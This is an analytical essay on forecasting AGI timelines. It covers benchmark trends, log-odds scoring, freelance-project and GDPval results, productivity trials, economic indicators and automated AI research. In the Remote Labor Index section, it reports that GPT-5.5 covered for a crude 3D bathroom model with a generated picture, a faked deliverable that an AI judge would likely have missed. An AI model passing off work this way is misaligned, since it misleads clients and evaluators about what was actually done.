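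METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This supports short timelines, but benchmark designers may choose subjects where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, found that a single curve fitted progress from June 2023 to February 2026 remarkably well, but it covered only machine-learning tasks, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) still warned that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

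### Why S-shaped scores mislead

Forecasters who follow domains where progress is slow usually see only percentage scores, which can make steady progress look like a long standstill followed by a sudden leap. On many benchmarks, a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. The curve is flat at the bottom, where nearly every task is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Epoch AI fits such curves to put models on one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

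Log-odds correct for this shape, because equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log-odds:

| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | +0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | +0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | +0.40 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | +0.71 |

A rise from 2% to 4% represents nearly as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than a rise from 45% to 55%.

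A model's ability to do office errands might grow by 0.8 log-odds every three months, starting from a score of 1%. After a year it would score 20%, and a sceptic could fairly say that it fails at four tasks out of five. After another year it would score 86%. The score would rise by 19 points in the first year and 66 in the second, although the underlying improvement was the same. The sceptic could therefore underestimate the model's progress, while an enthusiast who saw only the second year could wrongly report a breakthrough.

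Low scores are noisy, though. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the difference between 2% and 4% is two tasks, which could easily be luck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100%, and that guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A score of 27% on that kind of test is therefore little evidence of ability.

Log-odds also don't measure ability itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a person whose chance of beating an opponent on a mathematics test goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Each step is one unit in log-odds, but the person hasn't necessarily learned the same amount of mathematics each time. The S-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a domain just because scores are still low, but it can't show how much work remains before an AI could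 do the job.

### Whether benchmark scores share a general factor

Models' rankings on different benchmarks are quite similar, which suggests that skills such as mathematics and computer use are not entirely separate. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so changing the subject made little difference.

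Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first component, captured about half the variation. It gave positive weights of similar size to tests of science, programming, mathematics and game playing, so it seems to measure general capability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks and also found strong positive correlations among the scores.

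The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Erdil had similarly noticed in 2025 that the best models at programming contests were not the best at ordinary software engineering.

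Correlations can make skills look more closely connected than they are. For example, a company might have two teams working independently, one on mathematics and the other on computer use. Over four years, its models might score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics, and 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in computer use. The scores would correlate perfectly, but only because both rose over time. Epoch AI warns about this effect, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A better test would compare models released within the same few months. Epoch AI also had to fill in many missing scores for the component analysis using the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than it was.

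The imaginary company's models are also still bad at using computers. Krakauer notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has, but AGI depends on the number. A forecaster can infer from a strong general factor that next year's model will probably be better at most tasks on the benchmark list, but not that it will be good enough at any particular one, or good at tasks missing from the list.

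Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for the work on each skill. Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training mainly to predict the next word. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but Epoch AI counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent one.

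### Games without instructions

A stronger test of generality is to give models tasks that nobody has trained them for, as the ARC-AGI benchmarks aim to do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the best models scored under 1%.

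By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Scores also rose on the earlier ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%.

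In 2025 Erdil said that a sudden, large improvement at Pokémon, and especially at games for which models had no walkthrough, would shift his views more than even the fast growth in AI companies' revenue. The improvement at Pokémon came within months. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model finishing Pokémon Blue with the help of software that turned parts of the game into text. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the harder case of games without a walkthrough, and models went from solving almost none of it to solving most of it in eight months. Anyone who still expects agency to take decades because there is no steep trend should explain why the rise on ARC-AGI-3 isn't one.

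There are three possible explanations. Companies had eight months to practise on games in the same style, so the games were more familiar in November than in March. The adapted setup added thirty points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, so engineers' choices about how to connect a model to a task still matter a great deal. The most important explanation is that a game has a definite end, and a program can tell whether the player has won. ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can cope with unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't test whether they can tell a useful evaluation from a useless one. METR's researchers found in the same month that models couldn't make that distinction.

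### One rising ability or many separate ones

The two readings lead to different predictions about skills that nobody has paid to train. If one general ability is rising, those skills should improve anyway, perhaps with a delay. If skills are separate, the untrained ones should not improve until a company collects data for them.

AI companies spend heavily on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. This suggests that training on code doesn't automatically improve everything else, though Epoch AI points out that companies might buy such data and also see a lot of transfer from it. Even if transfer is weak, AI could keep improving broadly for as long as investors pay for what the writer Steve Newman calls "putting an insane number of things in distribution", or including every kind of task in the training data. AGI could still arrive early then, but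 its date would depend on money as much as on science. A fall in investment would delay it more than someone who believes in one general ability would expect.

Some researchers who train models see both patterns. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was asked why superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. Millidge's main guess was that models would master everything people put into a benchmark and still fall short in the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI and find it rather dumb about a month later. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and its remaining weaknesses then hold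 back the rest. Schulman found it hard to predict how many more times this would happen, much as Erdil and Barnett were unsure how many domains were left.

For computer work that a program can check, the evidence favours the view that a single ability is rising and reaches some kinds of task later than others. Desktop tasks went from far behind coding to the human level in about a year, and unfamiliar games took eight months. A forecaster can reasonably use a doubling time of four to seven months for such work, even where models are still weak. Progress on physical work looks slower, although the evidence is thin, and the row for 20 months may fit it better.

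Judgment is the hardest ability to forecast, because METR has only just started measuring it and one measurement doesn't show a trend. It also matters for more milestones than physical skill does. An AI with no physical skill could meet the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, or do nearly all the desk work in LEAP's definition of AGI, but it would have to recognise which experiments are worth running. So far, the models that can finish a week's programming are bad at that.

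## Reading the evidence from workplaces and the economy

Many people judge AI by jobs, productivity and growth rather than by benchmarks. They see little change in the economy and conclude that AI can't be close to doing most work. This is a sensible check because firms don't keep paying for work they can't use, and nobody can train a model to raise GDP the way they can train it to pass coding tests. But economic statistics can stay flat for years while the technology improves.

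AI shows up in economic statistics only after a system can do some work, firms adopt it, and their output changes as a result. A bank might wait years for its regulator's approval before letting a capable model write compliance reports. Another bank might adopt the model at once and gain nothing, because the same overworked lawyer still has to review every report.

Even successful adoption of AI can be hard to see in productivity figures. Suppose AI could help with 40% of an economy's work, firms that use it do a quarter of that work, and it saves them 20% of the labour that work requires. Output per hour would rise by roughly 0.4 × 0.25 × 20%, or 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth.

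Most definitions of AGI concern only the first step.

### The case for slow spread

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the most complete case that AI will change the world slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will soon escape human control.

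Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion, the slow part, is when people and organisations take up the products and rearrange their work around them. Benchmarks mostly measure invention, and Narayanan stresses in slides on the essay that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail ability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit its speed.

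Electricity is the standard example. Early factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that AI will be used first inside AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research the day it is ready, without needing a hospital board's approval or rebuilding a factory. If that research speeds up as much as Kokotajlo expects, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay the arrival of much better AI. Such AI might also be easier to adopt than today's, since it could learn a firm's procedures much as a new employee does.

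The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint 2025 essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. On that view, both sides should expect ordinary-looking economic effects in 2026, so those effects can't do much to show which side is right.

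The argument about diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect automated hospitals late, but a much weaker reason to expect a late arrival for an AI that could run a hospital, or for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs only one customer.

### Whole projects and set tasks

Tests on realistic work measure ability more directly. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork who had done them for real clients. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

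When the index came out in late 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 38, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Some of that rise came from better test conditions. The testers raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent that criticised the first agent's work until it had no more objections. Real customers could do the same, so the higher score is a fair measure of what AI can do. But the models themselves improved by less than the scores suggest.

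The best model tested still fails at about five projects out of six, as a sceptic can point out. But on an S-shaped curve, scores rise slowly at first, so low scores understate progress. The rise to 15.8% equals 2.0 in log-odds and took less than a year. Another rise of that size would take the score to 58%. A projection from two points deserves little weight, but the rise is a reason not to treat 15.8% as a sign that AGI is far off.

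Models look much more capable on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, according to *GDPval* (2026). Experts compare a model's output with a person's and choose the one they prefer. When OpenAI launched the benchmark in September 2025, experts rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's on nearly half of the tasks, The Decoder reported. A few weeks later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

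The simplest explanation for this gap is that errors compound. If a project has ten parts and an AI gets each one right 83% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 16% of the time. A GDPval task is more like one of those parts. The expert who wrote it has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files, and the model answers once, so there are no later stages for an error to affect.

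Compounding can't be the main reason, though, because it would make AI fail more often on longer projects. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken people longer. AI took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but it failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. So although the time horizon works well for software, it is a poor guide to this kind of work.

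Missing skills seem to matter more. Many freelance projects require looking closely at an image, listening to a recording or operating professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. Among the projects that earlier agents failed, 46% had poor-quality work and 36% were incomplete, and some were both.

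The two benchmarks also cover different work. More than 80% of the deliverables in GDPval are PDFs, spreadsheets or files in a mixed "other" category. The Decoder (2025) suggests that neat formatting may sway the graders, since models did much worse on plain text. So the gap comes partly from the breadth of work tested, and GDPval might be the better guide for a company that mostly produces reports.

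Checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. Catching the fake bathroom picture required opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI is still bad at using 3D software. Forecasters should be wary of high scores on professional work when only another AI has graded it.

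Neither benchmark includes working with a client over weeks, which the Remote Labor Index excludes by design. A perfect score on both would not be enough to meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

The evidence that AI raises output is mixed even at software companies. Higher output should appear there first, because these companies adopted AI early and coding is what it does best.

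In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had thought AI was speeding them up, and their estimates of the time it saved were about 40 percentage points too high. People with long AGI timelines have quoted this result ever since, often without giving its date.

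A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up the work, but METR doesn't trust the estimate. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest gains from the data, so the true benefit is probably bigger.

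| Evidence | People | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | Time per task | 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 10 developers | Time per task | 18% shorter (range 38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| METR's second trial, new developers | 47 developers | Time per task | 4% shorter (range 15% shorter to 9% longer) |
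| Microsoft, January to April 2026 | Tens of thousands of engineers | Merged code changes | 24% more |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Own estimate of the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Own estimate of speed | 3 times as fast |

The ranges are METR's confidence intervals, and both intervals for the second trial include no effect at all.

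The Microsoft figure comes from Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. Engineers who adopted the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI merged about 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted through the four months of data and was in addition to any gains from older AI tools. The study was not a randomised trial, and a merged change can be trivial, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge.

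The same study shows that a tool can spread unevenly even within one software company. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had used it recently as when none had. If programmers at Microsoft need to see a colleague use a tool their employer provides before trying it, accountants at a small firm will probably take longer.

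Self-reported gains are the largest in the table. METR asked about speed and value separately because AI makes it tempting to do work that is quick but not very important. For example, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon and count it as days saved, even though the project hardly needed one. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated how much more valuable their work had become. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

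The table as a whole suggests that AI was giving programmers useful but not dramatic gains by early 2026, far from both the threefold speedup people reported and the 19% slowdown. Everything in the table predates the models METR tested in November.

### Faster ideas and the same laboratories

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck. Computer engineers express this as Amdahl's law:

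overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times as fast that work becomes. If a biologist spends 30% of a project at a desk and AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the project becomes only 1.37 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast. For a mathematician who spends 95% of a project at a desk, the same tenfold gain makes the project about 6.9 times as fast.

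*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that makes room for about 18% more work.

But in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. AI can supply more ideas without increasing the number a laboratory can test.

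Scientists also have to check what AI produces. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. Codreanu told Hall that the checking varies a lot by field: a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories, said machines can automate only a limited range of real experiments, mostly in chemistry.

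The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users, and all these figures reflect their own impressions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a similar concentration in records of actual use. In more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. Even so, 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

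Bottlenecks explain how AI can help individual researchers a lot without producing many new medicines. They are weaker evidence about AGI itself, because even an AI that could do every desk job would have to wait for the results of experiments on mice.

### Jobs, growth and revenue

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve signs of AI-driven explosive growth in the American economy. In May, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain, had not broken from its recent level. One of the two strong signs was the rising share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share had been rising since long before ChatGPT, so we can infer little about AI from it.

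Employment looks almost as steady, except among young workers. The lab used payroll records from 25,000 firms, covering the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employment grew by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0% in the least exposed. For workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and rose by 2.0% in the least exposed. By April 2026, these rates add up to about 12% fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations and 7% more in the least exposed. These young workers made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a sharp fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

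Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The lab's review includes a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall to remote work, and a third suggests that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. However, occupations in which people hand whole tasks to AI have done worse than those in which they mostly work alongside it, which suggests that AI played a part.

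Surveys of employers also show only a small effect. In S&P Global's survey, the share of respondents who said AI had reduced their staff over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share who said it had increased their staff. This difference doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that projects involving AI on Upwork, the source of the Remote Labor Index's projects, had larger budgets and more hours of work.

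Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. Its run rate was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to the company's filing with the American securities regulator, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it can exceed what a company has earned. Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which is equivalent to $67 billion a year.

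| Indicator | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total factor productivity | No break from recent levels | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI | Growing by 1.1% a year | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| The same, workers aged 22 to 25 | Falling by 3.8% a year | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Freelance projects AI can complete | 15.8%, up from 2.5% in less than a year | Center for AI Safety |
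| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $81 billion at the end of October | EconoTimes |

The fast and slow figures are compatible. Anthropic's $81 billion a year is enormous for one young company, but it is less than a tenth of one percent of world GDP. If it tripled every year, it would reach about 2% after three years. Most of that increase would come in the last year, so someone who watched only GDP would notice it very late.

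Tripling for three years is a big assumption. Anthropic itself warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The company is still planning for much more business. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue.

Revenue is still the best of these indicators for someone trying to forecast when AGI will arrive, because customers start paying long before national statistics change. It also provides evidence of usefulness that a benchmark can't. But it doesn't show breadth of ability. Revenue could grow enormously from programming alone, and a forecaster who treated that growth as evidence about AI's ability to do nursing would be generalising from a narrow success.

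### How soon the world changes after AGI

Cotra points out that people can share a short timeline to AGI and still differ greatly on how soon the world changes after it. For example, two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2030. One thinks AI will design robots and build factories so quickly that the economy is unrecognisable by 2035. The other thinks permits, power stations, customers and voters will delay these changes, and expects 2035 to look much like 2029 with better software. They would disagree about whether AI will "transform the world within ten years", even though they expect AGI at the same time.

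The growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected show this kind of disagreement. Every forecaster had to assume that the rapid scenario would come true by 2030, so differing timelines don't explain the gap between their forecasts. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the American economy in about 20 years, while the median AI expert forecast 5.3%, which would double it in about 13.

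Some people in this debate have much faster growth in mind than either forecast. Erdil and Barnett discussed growth of 30% a year, at which an economy doubles in less than three years. Economists can point out that electricity, computers and the internet never produced growth close to that. Forecasters who expect explosive growth answer that none of those technologies could replace the workers who invent, build and repair everything else. Present GDP figures can't settle this disagreement, because nobody has yet observed an economy with a technology that could.

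A low growth forecast doesn't imply a long AGI timeline, though newspapers often treat it as if it did. An economist who expects growth of 3.5% in the 2040s may think that AGI will arrive in 2030 or that it won't arrive this century. The only way to find out which is to ask the economist about AGI directly.

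## Deciding whether automated AI research would supply the missing abilities

AI still fails at most freelance projects and at designing useful evaluations. Anyone who expects it to keep improving at a steady pace can fairly conclude that AGI is a long way off. Kokotajlo doesn't expect a steady pace, and thinks AI companies only need to build a model that can do AI research. In this view, the automated researchers will then work out how to build an AI that learns everything else, so the companies don't need to teach their models architecture, music transcription and office errands one by one.

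Breadth matters less to people with short timelines because they expect automated AI research to supply the missing abilities. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and a lot of it is programming. But the argument holds only if AI can take over the research, including the judgment it requires, and if this speeds up progress enormously.

### The software-only singularity

Automated research would have its most extreme effect in a software-only singularity. As Erdil explained the idea to Patel, a company has a fixed stock of computing hardware and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Once its AI can do research, a loop begins:

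1. The AI finds better algorithms.
2. With those algorithms, the same hardware can train a more capable AI or run more copies of it.
3. The improved AI does research faster, so it finds the next improvement sooner.

If the loop keeps going for long enough before it fizzles out, the company might get ten years of progress in six months.

The loop can also fizzle out early, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Each gain in research ability has to more than offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. Suppose that every time the software becomes twice as efficient, research goes *s* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. Then:

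time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *d* / *s*

If *s* is larger than *d*, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *d* is larger, progress slows down, even with AI doing all the research. With a first doubling that takes six months, the difference soon becomes huge:

| Research speed (*s*) | Work needed (*d*) | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
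| 2 | 1.5 | 25% less time than the last | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 2 | The same time as the last | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 | 25% more time than the last | 16.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, an endless series of doublings would take only two years, which is where the word "singularity" comes from. Real algorithms would reach some limit first. In the bottom row, a company has fully automated its research, but there is no explosion. So someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and still expect AGI much later.

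Setting *s* at 2 assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. They may not, because researchers have to test their ideas, and the hardware for testing is fixed. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the labour then makes research only 1.41 times as fast. If *d* is 1.5, as in the top row, each doubling would take 6% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take 6.6 years instead of 1.9.

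People who believe in the loop can reasonably reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments after each doubling, *s* goes back up to 2. Whether they can depends on how much researchers learn about large models from small ones. The outcome depends on whether *s* or *d* is larger, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell, so people with only slightly different estimates can expect completely different futures.

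### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November report is the best evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that recent progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

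The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

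Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, since companies also keep buying more chips. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and according to Cotra its reasons were redacted.

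nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, responded to the report with a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public index also doubled in pace, in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which large-scale reinforcement learning trains to think through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a separate doubling, one might expect the best models to be improving at four times the original rate by now. Instead each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

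This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. It also fits METR's view of late 2025. But METR's 80% is about why progress is still fast now, and METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not. Outsiders can't do much to resolve this yet, but they will be able to before long, because a feedback loop should keep bending the line upwards, whereas OpenAI's progress settled into a new straight line after its jump.

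### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra concludes that AI must speed up a company's researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the company's pace of progress.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and only algorithmic progress is speeding up. If algorithms previously supplied half of the growth in capability, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

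Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour. In the Cobb-Douglas model, doubling research speed without extra chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a gain of roughly ten times, as if every researcher could do ten days' work in a day. Having ten times as many staff would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

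If researchers are ten times as productive and the gain keeps growing, superintelligence could be less than a year away. Cotra calls this the naive extrapolation and stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain, about twelvefold, but their self-reports are informal.

Other evidence suggests a large gain but not clearly a tenfold one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If a line of code is worth as much now as then, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be wordier, which would make each line worth less.

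METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that does not rely on self-reports. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the experiment had no group working without AI, it measures only the gain from upgrading the model. Four such upgrades would multiply to a speedup of about ten times. But the experiment covered a single task with a clear measure of success, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

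### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The AI Futures Project's November forecast replaced one less than three months old. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had given median dates for the Automated Coder of January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

They had three ways to date the Automated Coder, based on METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes software engineers. All three gave similar dates. The authors liked uplift best, because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace engineers, or whether any would. The simplest version of their method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

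months until the Automated Coder = *m* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift at which a company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI, and *m* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5. The gain from AI therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows what matters:

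| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Doubling time of 20 months | Late 2033 |

Someone who thinks AI barely helps programmers today but accepts Kokotajlo's growth rate would get a date only two years later than his. But the growth rate is poorly known. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4, which means a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because one model had been unusually good, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly out of respect for more cautious colleagues.

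In METR's survey, technical workers said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The value added by AI therefore rose from 30% to 100%, doubling about every seven months. They expected their work to be only 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, which would slow the doubling time to about 20 months. These expectations are far from Kokotajlo's, although the value of someone's work isn't the same as coding speed.

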